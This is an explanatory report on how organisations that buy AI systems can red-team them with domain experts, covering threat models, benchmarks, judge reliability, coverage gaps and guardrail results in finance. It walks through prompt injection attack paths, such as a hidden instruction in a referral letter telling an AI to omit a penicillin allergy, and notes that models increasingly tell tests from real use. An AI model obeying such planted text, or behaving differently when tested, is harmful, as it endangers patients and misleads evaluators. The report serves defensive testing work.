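# Customer-run adversarial testing of vendor AI systems by domain experts

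## What it means for a customer to test a bought AI system

In customer-run adversarial testing, an organisation that has bought an AI system tries to make it fail, usually with help from domain experts. These are people with working knowledge of the field where the system will be used, who may know nothing about machine learning. A hospital might ask its pharmacists to attack an AI ward assistant before nurses start using it, or a bank might give its compliance officers a week to try to break a new customer-service chatbot. The vendor (in law often the "provider") builds and supplies the system, and the customer (in law often the "deployer") buys it for its own work.

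The vendor has normally tested the system already, but as a product for many buyers, each of whom connects it to different records, gives it different powers and puts it in front of different staff. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Customers' own tests are harder to make reliable for the same reason.

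Customers rarely publish what they find, so most of the evidence comes from researchers and vendors. Vendors have an interest in making their testing look good.

### The model and the layers around it

The model is the trained network, which takes in text or images and produces a response. The application is the model together with its instructions, data, tools, filters and users. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) makes much the same distinction and calls the application an AI system.

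Take a hospital that buys an assistant for its wards. Clinicians ask about a patient, and the assistant answers from the record and drafts medication orders for them to sign. The vendor may have trained the model or may rent it from a larger company. Around it the hospital adds or configures several layers:

- instructions, the standing text that precedes every conversation, such as an order to answer only from the record and the hospital's protocols;
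- documents that the assistant searches, among them dosing protocols and letters from outside clinics;
- tools, meaning functions that the model can call, here a lookup of laboratory results and a form for draft orders;
- user permissions, which settle whose records a nurse may open and whether the assistant searches with that nurse's rights or through a wider account;
- a guardrail, a separate filter that labels inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe;
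- staff procedures, such as who checks a draft order and how much time they have for it.

A guardrail's recall is the share of unsafe items it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items it wrongly flags. A filter that blocks every mention of morphine might have excellent recall for dangerous advice about morphine, but it would be useless on a ward because it would also block the harmless mentions.

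Any of these layers can have a fault even when the model works as designed. If the hospital leaves last year's dosing protocol in the folder, the assistant will quote that protocol correctly and give the wrong dose. If the search account has access to every ward's records, anyone with a login can use the assistant to look up a colleague's psychiatric history. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case from Microsoft's testing of its own products. A video-processing application used an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common video tool, and a specially made file could have given an attacker access to internal resources. The fix was to update FFmpeg and isolate it from the network.

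*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) also points out that engineers can build a secure system from insecure parts if they put proper controls around them, and that parts which are safe on their own can combine into something unsafe. So the hospital can't judge from the model's score alone whether the whole system is safe.

### Red teaming and its neighbours

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm, to find weaknesses before others do. The "red" comes from Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice from there through Cold War simulations at the RAND Corporation to the US National Security Agency, whose red teams assessed the security of classified systems in the 1980s. For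 AI, the glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* from NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as a "structured testing effort" to find weaknesses in an AI system, often in collaboration with its developers, though a customer may have to work without their help.

A red team begins with a threat model, a statement of who might attack or misuse the system, by what means, in what setting and with what harm. For the ward assistant, the threat might be an outsider who can get a letter into a patient's file and wants to corrupt the summary that doctors read. The attack path is the sequence of steps from the first input to the harmful result. In this example, the outsider writes a referral letter and hides an instruction in white type for any AI reading it to leave out allergies. A clerk files the letter, and a nurse later asks the assistant for a summary. The summary omits the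 patient's penicillin allergy, and a doctor in a hurry signs a draft order for penicillin.

The white line is a prompt injection, which is text placed in a system's input, or in material it reads, that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the same trick with a hidden line in an email, and say it works because language models have difficulty separating instructions from data. In one of their own operations, the testers first used injections in a language with little training data to learn which internal functions existed. They then planted another injection that made the application write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data.

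Benchmarking, unlike red teaming, means running a fixed set of inputs and scoring the answers by fixed rules. A set meant for any model or application is a generic test suite. The hospital could put a thousand standard harmful requests to its assistant, count the refusals, and do the same with a rival product. That makes comparison easy, as Bullwinkel and colleagues grant, but a benchmark measures only harms that somebody has already thought of, while red teaming takes more human work and can find new ones. A generic suite is also written with particular users and threats in mind, perhaps a stranger asking how to make a poison, whereas the hospital's assistant has to answer a tired nurse asking about a child's dose. The threat-model coverage gap is the difference between the users and threats a test was written for and those the deployed system meets.

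Automation has made the two activities harder to tell apart, and both now tend to report an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that produce the harmful result. This rate depends heavily on how testers measure it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat it as an estimate of a probability, which has no definite value until the tester specifies what counts as success, how the attackers' goals are distributed and what conditions they work under. Suppose an attack on the ward assistant works one time in twenty. A tester who scores each try separately would report about 5%, while a colleague who allows twenty independent tries and counts a success if any of them works would report about 64% (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>) for the same assistant.

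Results also depend on the judge, which is the person, rule or model that decides whether a response counts as a failure. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safety training. With a rule-based judge, the success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, it was 64% and 36%, which reverses the ranking.

Penetration testing comes from computer security. The Open Risk Manual's *Penetration Testing* entry gives NIST's definition, in which assessors work under specific constraints and try to circumvent a system's security features. IEEE's *Penetration Testing* sorts these tests by what the tester knows at the start: only the target's identity (black-box), partial information such as a low-privilege account (grey-box), or full documentation and source code (white-box). At the hospital, a grey-box tester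 with an ordinary nurse's login might try to reach another ward's records through the server behind the assistant, possibly without ever asking the assistant a question.

Model validation is a banking term. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), it means evaluating whether a model performs as expected, including its reliability and limits. The guidance excludes generative AI, but the same kind of evaluation can be applied to it. The hospital could draw 500 past cases at random, have the assistant summarise each one, and count how many summaries omit something the treating doctor recorded. This would estimate how often the assistant fails on ordinary cases, whereas a red team deliberately searches for failures, so its findings are a poor guide to how often they occur.

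### Who can run the tests

Five kinds of tester can do this work, and they differ a good deal in what they can see.

| Tester | What it can see | What it knows of the field | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's staff | The model and its unreleased versions; seldom a customer's documents or procedures | Often little about one hospital or bank | The vendor's management |
| Outsiders hired by the vendor | Whatever the vendor opens to them | Often a great deal, in areas the vendor chose | The vendor, by contract |
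| Customer's staff | The application as deployed and the work around it; seldom the model's inner workings | The most, local habits included | The customer's management |
| Outsiders hired by the customer | What the customer opens and the vendor's terms allow | Varies with the firm | The customer, by contract |
| Public bodies | What law or an agreement with the vendor gives them | Strongest in the risks they exist to study | Government |

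By October 2024, Microsoft's in-house testing team had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Yet Bullwinkel and colleagues report that in several operations the team had to call in subject specialists, because neither its own members nor a language model acting as judge could assess the content. They name medicine among the fields where model judges are less reliable.

Vendors also hire such specialists from outside. Ahmad and colleagues list law and medicine among the fields OpenAI has drawn on, and describe access ranging from early models without safeguards to the finished product. Even the finished product, as shipped, doesn't include any particular hospital's protocols. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), payment to outside assessors never depends on the results, but they sign non-disclosure agreements and the company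 reviews and approves what they publish. A prospective customer may therefore see only a summary. OpenAI also separates red teaming, which stress-tests particular safeguards, from "subject-matter expert probing", in which specialists try realistic tasks of their own and rate the model's help. A pharmacist who spends a day putting normal orders through the ward assistant is doing something closer to probing.

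The customer's staff can see problems that the vendor cannot, but they lack most of the vendor's information about the system. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that banks may not receive a vendor's code, data or methodology. Its guidance also offers a useful standard for choosing testers, "effective challenge", which requires expertise, independence and enough standing to bring about changes. For example, a head nurse who lobbied for the purchase knows the ward but is hardly independent, while a junior pharmacist may be independent but have no power to delay the launch.

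Hiring outsiders can supply the independence, but the customer still shapes what they look for. In *Organization Matters (2025)*, an interview study, participants from outsourcing firms that test other companies' AI systems described red teaming as a simulated attack aimed at technical risks. Another participant in industry worked from a list of keywords and said the team's discussions went no further than the list. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that requirements for testers ranged from none at all to a professional licence. They then ran 22,500 simulated attacks with an AI attacker, varying only the instructions. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm and less often when they included explicit definitions of harm. Human testers may respond differently.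 Still, if a hospital's brief mentions only data leaks, the testers will probably report little about problems with doses.

Public bodies sometimes get deeper access than any customer. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety (2025)*, a second-hand summary of an OpenAI update, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had non-public testing resources and roughly weekly meetings while it tested safeguards against biological misuse. But a national institute is unlikely to check a single hospital's dosing folder. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You (2025)* finds broad support for large public programmes of third-party testing but few attempts to run one. Public bodies can also pair organisations using AI with specialist testers, as a Singapore pilot did.

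### What counts as AI red teaming

A hospital that hires "a red team" may get quite different things, because specialists disagree about what the term covers.

Sinha and colleagues hold that AI red teaming is a specialised form of cyber red teaming. They define a red team by adversary emulation, in which testers copy the goals, resources and methods of a plausible attacker. Real attackers take the easiest way in, whether through the model or through ordinary software, so a team that tests only one of these is not emulating a real attacker. They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported scanning the system or agreeing terms with its owner beforehand. Joining the two fields would give AI testers the written rules of engagement used in cyber red teaming, which fix scope,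 limits and legal protection. Some critics reply that AI is fundamentally different from software and that borrowed rules will hold the field back. Sinha and colleagues answer that the vulnerabilities are of the same kind even if the systems are not.

Majumdar and colleagues describe red teaming as a collaborative exercise rather than a strictly adversarial one. People from several disciplines ask whether a system works for its users' interests, whether it could work against them, and what the organisation has done or neglected to do that might lead to failure in practice. The exercise should start before the system is built, with the question of whether the problem needs AI at all. On this view, the ward assistant can fail without an attacker, for example when a nurse asks an ordinary question about a child, the assistant answers from the adult protocol, and the nurse acts on the answer.

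Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft already test as both attackers and ordinary users, including a chatbot user in distress. They think harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user stumbles on it than when an attacker extracts it. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners who design and evaluate red-teaming datasets. They concluded that the practitioners' thinking about risk overlooks the context of use and the particular user, and they argue that an inherited focus on hostile actors pushes everyday harms aside.

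The two positions are closer than they sound, since both groups want tests of whole systems. Majumdar and colleagues borrow freely from cybersecurity, and Sinha and colleagues tell red teams to consult psychologists or chemists when the harms call for it. They still disagree about whether a test without an attacker should be called red teaming, and the worry about a wide definition is fair. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, had already called the term a "big-tent idea" and warned that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater".

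The narrow definition is less useful to a customer, though, because it would leave out the test of a child's dose, which a pharmacist would think to try and a security specialist might not. This report uses "red teaming" for both kinds of test and notes each time whether the tester played an attacker or an ordinary user.

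## How generic test suites work and what they leave out

To build a generic test suite, its makers list the harms they care about, write prompts for each, choose attack techniques, pick a judge to mark the responses, and average the marks into a score. They can leave something out at any step, and the final score won't show it.

AILuminate, a test suite for general-purpose chatbots, is a convenient example because its developer, MLCommons, published most of the method. MLCommons is a non-profit consortium of technology companies, academics and others. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 of the suite.

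### From a list of harms to a grade

Most of AILuminate's 12 hazard categories cover things that hardly anyone wants a chatbot to help with, such as violent crime or chemical weapons. One category, "specialized advice", includes health, financial and legal questions, but its marking rule is odd from a hospital's point of view. Advice passes if it carries a disclaimer, and annotators are instructed not to check whether it is accurate. If the ward assistant recommended ten times the right dose of morphine and added that the reader should consult a professional, it would pass. Ghosh and colleagues list inaccurate medical advice among the hazards that the suite does not cover.

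Other test makers leave some harms out on purpose. On 1 December 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index that combines five evaluations into one score. According to the firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index starts with harms that almost everyone condemns. It omits bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgment, and data privacy, where it depends on context. That is a sensible way to begin ranking models, but much of what worries a hospital or a bank depends on judgment and context. For its own work in finance, Bloomberg (2025) places categories such as confidential disclosure and financial services misconduct alongside the general MLCommons list.

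A buyer can't count on a test suite's makers to point out what it leaves out. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for risks defined in advance and only 34% explicitly state which risks they cover.

A suite can also list a harm but leave out the setting in which it would occur. AILuminate sends one prompt and marks one response, with no patient record or dosing protocol, so it can't show what happens when a nurse asks four questions about adults and then one about a child. Its prompts are in American English and follow US cultural norms. Suites for agents, meaning models that carry out tasks by calling tools, are closer to real work but still simplify it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) maps 40 of them. The nine that deal mainly with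 several agents working together all run in a sealed-off test environment with a restricted set of tools.

Testing a system outside the setting where it will be used can make it look worse as well as better. Artificial Analysis adds no safety filter when it tests models with downloadable weights, so its scores may understate how safe such a model is when a hospital runs it behind a good filter.

AILuminate's prompts imitate two kinds of user. One asks outright for something harmful, while the other knows a little about AI safety and offers a misleading excuse, such as claiming to be an AI-safety researcher. Neither reads the response and tries again. Ghosh and colleagues warn that an expert who adapted to a particular model would get a substantially higher share of unsafe responses. In a pilot for them, the testing company PRISM Eval raised the effectiveness of its prompts from 8% to 78%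 in fewer than five rounds of optimisation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate under standard use, but that safety fell for every model tested when the prompts included jailbreaks.

### Judges and leaked answers

People are too slow to mark 12,000 responses, so AILuminate uses a group of language models and checks their marks against human ratings of a small sample. MLCommons tuned the group to let few unsafe responses through, so it also marks many safe ones as unsafe. For a separate jailbreak suite, MLCommons says that the judge's error rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions.

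Model judges perform worst where specialist customers most need them. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* that the judges were unreliable at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, but more reliable on overt harms such as violence. One likely reason, given in the review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), is that a judge from the same family as the model it marks may be unable to recognise errors that both make.

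Sometimes a judge lacks the evidence it needs to detect a fault. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted faults in 416 runs of an agent working with patient records. In 38 of those runs the agent skipped a laboratory check, and the original benchmark's grader accepted all 38. Model judges that saw only the final answer couldn't detect errors that left the answer unchanged, and they wrongly flagged 56% of the correct runs. Judges combined with a rule-based checker that had the full record caught 97% of the planted faults. A bank or hospital may therefore improve its judge more by giving it the full record than by buying a more capable model.

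Model judges can also mark safe responses as unsafe. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), two physicians reviewed 46 clinical responses that one model judge had marked unsafe and another safe, and judged all 46 safe. But professional knowledge alone doesn't make a person a reliable judge. The researchers had to discard a third physician's labels for this set because that reviewer had called 87.8% of the responses unsafe, after calling 5.8% unsafe in an earlier set, and had given nearly identical reasons for most of them.

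Generic test suites also become less informative once they are public, because a vendor can train on them, either deliberately or because they ended up in a large scrape of the web. Scores then rise faster than safety does. The clearest figures are for guardrails. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best guardrail on the public prompts, scored 91.0% on those but 33.8% on the new ones. *GuardNet* (2026) describes a detector that scored perfectly on a test overlapping with public data but caught nothing in a set it had not seen. Memorisation probably doesn't account for all of Qwen3Guard-8B's drop, since the new prompts also hid the harmful request in a context, while the public ones stated it openly.

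Suite makers keep parts of their tests secret so that vendors can't game them. AILuminate's official prompts are secret, and so are the details of its judge, because a vendor with a copy of the judge could install it as a filter and get a perfect score. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of test results, also uses private test items. This secrecy also prevents a customer from checking whether the prompts resemble anything its own staff would type.

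### What an average cannot register

AILuminate's score is the percentage of unsafe responses. The top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed threshold of 0.1% unsafe responses. The other grades compare a product's score with that of a reference system derived from the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. "Very Good" means at most half the reference's percentage of unsafe responses, so a buyer who sees that grade on a vendor's slide learns that the product did better than two small open models on these 12 hazards.

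The score is also an average, and a little algebra shows what that implies. Suppose a suite sorts its attacks into *n* categories, each combining a harm, a setting and a technique. Let *w<sub>i</sub>* be the share of the suite's attempts that fall in category *i*, and *p<sub>i</sub>* the share of those attempts that succeed. The attack success rate that the suite reports is then

reported rate = *w*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w<sub>n</sub>p<sub>n</sub>*

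The suite's makers set each hazard's weight in the overall score, and the weights add up to 1. AILuminate has 1,000 prompts for each of its twelve hazards, so each hazard has a weight of one twelfth. A chatbot that failed every prompt on specialised advice and passed all the others would score 8.3% unsafe overall, but it might be useless to a hospital or a bank.

If the suite omits category *k*, then *w<sub>k</sub>* = 0 and the term *w<sub>k</sub>p<sub>k</sub>* is zero whatever *p<sub>k</sub>* is. The reported rate would be the same whether attacks of that kind always failed or always succeeded, and repairing a weakness to them wouldn't change it. In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) make this point about prompt injection techniques and recommend reporting coverage, the share of known techniques that produced at least one success, next to the success rate.

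In real use, the success rates are weighted differently, depending on how people use and attack the system. In a hypothetical case, a suite reports a 1% success rate, but only 80% of attempts in real use fall in categories it covers. The other 20% fall in a category it omits, where 40% of attempts succeed.

| | Share of attempts in the suite | Share of attempts in use | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
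| Covered categories | 100% | 80% | 1% |
| Omitted category | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Overall success rate | 1% | 8.8% | |

The rate in use is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 40% = 8.8%, nearly nine times the suite's figure, and the omitted category accounts for ten of every eleven successful attacks. If the vendor halves the rate in the covered categories, the suite's figure falls from 1% to 0.5%, but the rate in use falls only from 8.8% to 8.4%.

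The customer doesn't know the 40% figure. If it has only the suite's 1% and a guess that a fifth of attempts will fall outside the suite, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.8% to 20.8%. If attackers learn which category works and put half of their attempts there, the rate rises to 20.5% without any change in the system. These figures are also slightly favorable to the suite, because they assume that the covered attacks succeed as often in the hospital's application as they did in the test.

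Yu and colleagues suggest a partial remedy: multiplying each category's failure rate by how common such requests are in real conversations. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of harmful requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones. Hateful requests were nearly three times as common as self-harm requests in a collection of real chats. The weighted estimates are about 1 failure per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 for hate, a much wider difference than the refusal rates suggest. A hospital could do the same with its own logs, but only for categories the test suite covers, because the others have no failure rate to multiply. The method also ignores severity. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish degrees of harm, and in the rest a rude reply can count as much as a dangerous one.

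Any test that finds nothing calls for similar caution. Bengio and colleagues state that failing to identify risks does not imply that the risks are low, since red teams often miss bugs, particularly when they have limited access or resources. They add that benchmarks fail to capture risks from using AI in new domains and for new tasks. A clean result, including one from a hospital's own red team, is evidence about the categories the testers tried, and its strength depends on how hard they tried.

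### The threat-model coverage gap

In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (September 2026), Gaikwad calls the mismatch between a test and real use the threat-model coverage gap. The note responds to studies in which automated attackers found more vulnerabilities than human attackers on standard benchmarks, and to readers who concluded that human testers were becoming dispensable. Gaikwad accepts the studies' results but disagrees with that conclusion. A benchmark uses a list of harms fixed in advance, so it measures how thoroughly an attacker searches the list but not whether the list is complete.

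Gaikwad argues largely from two older fields, one of which is cryptography. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged systems by their mathematics. In 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed fraud at cash machines, then one of the largest uses of cryptography, and found that almost all of it exploited faulty implementations, deployment mistakes and the banks' own procedures rather than the mathematics. Later researchers found other kinds of attack that the mathematicians had ruled out of scope, such as recovering a secret key from the time a calculation takes. These researchers had backgrounds that included hardware and engineering, and Gaikwad thinks that working harder on the mathematics would not have uncovered these attacks.

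From 1977 to 1993, the US Food and Drug Administration kept women of childbearing potential out of most early drug trials, so data on doses and side effects came mostly from men. Pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate oxygen in the blood, had a similar flaw because manufacturers calibrated them mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Researchers had documented the effect fifteen years earlier and nothing had come of it, so reporting a gap evidently doesn't ensure that anyone fixes it.

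In each case the test was sound for what it covered. The cash machine is the closest parallel to a customer's AI system, because its core had passed expert scrutiny and the weaknesses lay in how banks installed and ran it. A hospital that leaves an old dosing protocol in the assistant's folder makes the same kind of mistake.

Gaikwad's own experiment supports the narrower claim that a model's safety can vary by language. Gaikwad gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, 75 harmful requests in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The English requests produced no unsafe responses, while the translated ones produced 35 in 375 attempts (9.3%). A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, although a model judged the responses and no native speaker checked its judgments. A similar gap between professions is plausible, but it would need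 separate evidence.

Gaikwad's note proposes evaluating testers on two axes. The first is search efficiency, or how well they find failures within a stated threat model, and Gaikwad thinks automation is the right tool for this. The second is threat-model expansion, or how quickly they bring up kinds of harm that nobody had listed. Suppose a script makes 10,000 attempts on the ward assistant and finds 200 jailbreaks of a familiar sort, while a pharmacist makes 50 and finds that the assistant confuses two drugs with similar names. The script does much better on search efficiency, but only the pharmacist has found a new category of harm, which a single success rate for each would hide.

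### Whether a longer list would solve it

Test suites can grow to cover what they leave out. Once somebody has found a confusion between drug names, for example, the makers can write prompts for it, and it will count in every later test of every model. Test makers are already extending suites in this way. MLCommons commissioned psychiatrists at Stanford to mark responses about suicide and self-harm, because average annotators may miss some of what is unacceptable in them. In India, Tattle worked with social workers, psychologists and journalists to write 1,000 Hindi prompts for each of two hazards. For finance, MLCommons' *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026), a letter to the Financial Stability Board, describes a working group with several banks that is developing shared tests for AI agents.

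Gaikwad concedes that feedback from real incidents has probably done a lot of good. Another team had reported a 79% jailbreak rate for GPT-4 in late 2023, far above the 9.3% in the 2026 experiment, but the two figures come from different models and attacks, so they don't measure the change exactly. The feedback is limited by which incidents get reported. Databases of AI incidents draw mostly on English-language news, so suite makers rarely learn of harms to people whom that news doesn't cover. They presumably also rarely learn of a wrong dose that a hospital catches before it reaches the patient and handles internally.

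Adding tests doesn't necessarily add coverage, either. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is and how it handles harm that depends on context. A buyer might therefore learn very little from a ninth benchmark in the same style. Building a substantially different one is expensive. MLCommons says realistic tests for one sector need domain knowledge scattered across many institutions, and gives this as a reason to pool the work.

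Gaikwad goes further and argues that automated methods that work from a fixed list can't close the gap, because they don't infer that an entry is missing. This seems too strong. Yu and colleagues found that only two of the 210 benchmarks tested for entirely unforeseen behaviour, but those two found some, and one of them used tests written by a language model. Gaikwad says an automated attacker would refute the claim if it started from an English-centred list and found harms specific to other settings as often as people from those settings do. The 2026 experiment didn't test this.

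Even a very good shared suite would miss risks specific to one customer, such as last year's protocol in one hospital's folder or a search account that can open every ward's records. It could include a test for confusing two drug names, which is a danger in any hospital. MLCommons makes a related point in its letter, saying that a useful claim about an agent has to specify the operating context, the permitted and prohibited actions, and the institution's own controls. Extending a shared suite therefore works for harms that many customers share, once somebody has found and reported them, but each customer has to test for the rest.

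### Comparing one rate with another

A hospital may be able to use a suite to learn which of two models is safer, even if the suite can't predict how safe its own assistant will be, but the comparison takes some care. Chouldechova and colleagues find that red-teaming studies often compare results that weren't measured the same way. They liken this to judging a new treatment better in a clinical trial because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one.

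Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The first is conceptual coherence, which requires the two rates to estimate quantities worth comparing under matching threat models. In one of their examples, a study reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival. The study gave its own method 392 tries at each request and the rival only one, an advantage large enough to make even a very weak attack look strong. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, 50 times each to a small Llama 2 model at a very random setting. They got at least one success on 83% of the requests, compared with 88% for the best sophisticated jailbreak in an earlier study.

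The second condition is measurement validity, which means that the prompts and the judge must capture what the tester set out to measure. Prompts often don't. In one published set, ten prompts were supposed to violate OpenAI's rules on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one of them would clearly break the rules, seven were borderline and two were harmless. A high "success rate" on such prompts is weak evidence about a system's safety.

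Judges introduce errors of their own, and a formula shows how. If α is the true success rate, *r* the judge's recall and *f* its false positive rate, then on average

reported rate = *r*α + *f*(1 − α)

Suppose attacks on each of two assistants succeed half the time. On the first, the judge catches 76% of the successes and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless responses, so the reported rate is 0.76 × 50% + 0.16 × 50% = 46%. On the second, perhaps because that assistant writes in a different style, the judge catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the reported rate is 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, and the assistants are equally safe, but a buyer would see a difference of 14 percentage points. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore ask testers to report the judge's accuracy separately for each system.

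A hospital should be wary of comparing a vendor's attack success rate with its own. If the vendor reports 1% and the hospital's pharmacists succeed in 40% of their attempts, the vendor hasn't necessarily misled anyone, because the two tests had different goals, settings and judges. The pharmacists did find attacks that work. Their red teaming aimed to find examples rather than to measure, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt that kind from most of their criticism.

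Small differences between published scores may also be due to chance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark papers, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It also warns that a benchmark can give consistent scores and still leave out much of what it is supposed to measure.

Generic suites are best at revealing large differences between models tested under identical conditions. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested how much it would cost to get four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300. A bank choosing a model for its chatbot could reasonably use a result like this to shorten its list, and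 probably could not have produced it itself. An outside body also has no product to sell, which MLCommons counts among the main advantages of shared tests.

Generic test suites cover common harms that also matter to hospitals and banks. An assistant on a hospital ward shouldn't explain how to make a nerve agent, for example, but the hospital doesn't need to write a thousand prompts of its own to check. The better suites also penalise a model for refusing too much. The Artificial Analysis index pairs harmful requests with harmless ones of the same type, so a model can't score well by refusing everything. This matters on a ward, where most questions about morphine are legitimate.

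Suites are also cheap to repeat. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten well-chosen items could replace several of the individual benchmarks, cutting the cost by 97% or more. They also showed that the same statistical method can detect when a vendor has changed the model behind an unchanged interface. A hospital could use such a short test to learn whether the assistant its pharmacists examined in March is running on a different model in June.

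## Evidence from financial services

Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues at Bloomberg, which sells data and software to financial firms, studied whether general-purpose guardrails recognise the harms that matter in financial services. In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025), they listed harms for investment management and capital markets, then ran four guardrails on attacks that people had made on financial question-answering systems. They did not study consumer finance, and they note that banks and insurers may need a somewhat different list.

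### Harms that general lists leave out

The list has 14 categories. Some would appear on almost any list, such as offensive language and prompt injection, but others come straight from financial rules:

- Non-public information is what a firm knows about a company before the market does, such as a planned merger. An investment bank may hold secrets about several companies at once. If its assistant searches all the bank's files, a trader could receive one of them in answer to an innocent question, and trading on it could be a crime.
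- Market abuse includes trading strategies that manipulate the price of a stock or bond. An assistant could suggest one to a user who had no intention of breaking the law.
- Impartiality means not steering clients towards particular trades, brokers or price forecasts. "Should I buy SPY today?", a question about a large US index fund, counts as an unsafe input in this category.

Whether an answer breaks a rule can also depend on which firm gives it. Investment advice is the core business of many fund managers, so a fund recommendation from their chatbot may be appropriate. A data vendor that deploys the same chatbot could unintentionally become a provider of financial advice. A generic test suite has to grade the answer the same way for both firms.

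AILuminate, the general suite described earlier, passes financial advice if it comes with a disclaimer. Gehrmann and colleagues accept that this may suit the maker of a general-purpose model but say it may not fit the rules for financial firms. In the United States, recommendations must suit the client and have a reasonable basis, and a firm may need a supervisor's approval before it sends a message to many clients. If a broker's chatbot told a retired client to put all her savings into one penny stock, adding that this isn't financial advice wouldn't make the stock suitable for her. A disclaimer also wouldn't help if the chatbot leaked confidential information about a merger.

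Disclaimers still have some use. Gehrmann and colleagues suggest them for a system that summarises companies and has to answer sensitive questions, such as those about a company's record on child labour. In *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) weight each harmful answer by its severity and reduce that weight by at most a fifth if the answer has a disclaimer, because the user still gets the workable details. They chose that limit rather than measuring it, but it is probably closer to a compliance officer's view than fully passing an answer because it has a disclaimer.

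### What four guardrails caught

Gehrmann and colleagues took their data from four red-teaming events. The testers had backgrounds in security, AI engineering and finance, and all received training on the list of harms. They attacked whole applications, which answered questions using sources such as news and company filings. Some inputs were jailbreaks, and others were questions an ordinary client might ask.

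The events produced 10,400 inputs and 7,340 outputs. There were fewer outputs partly because built-in guardrails had stopped some responses. Annotators labelled 5,898 of the inputs and 772 of the outputs unsafe. For most items, at least three trained annotators voted on the label. Financial specialists also wrote 649 ordinary business queries that a good guardrail should let through.

The team tested four freely available guardrails: two versions of Meta's Llama Guard, Nvidia's AEGIS and Google's ShieldGemma. Each follows written instructions that list the forbidden categories. The team ran them first with their makers' lists and then with finance categories added.

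| Guardrail | Unsafe inputs caught, maker's list | Unsafe inputs caught, finance added | Ordinary queries flagged, maker's list | Ordinary queries flagged, finance added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7% | 2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 23% | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS | 17% | 22% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 35% | 0.0% | 32.8% |

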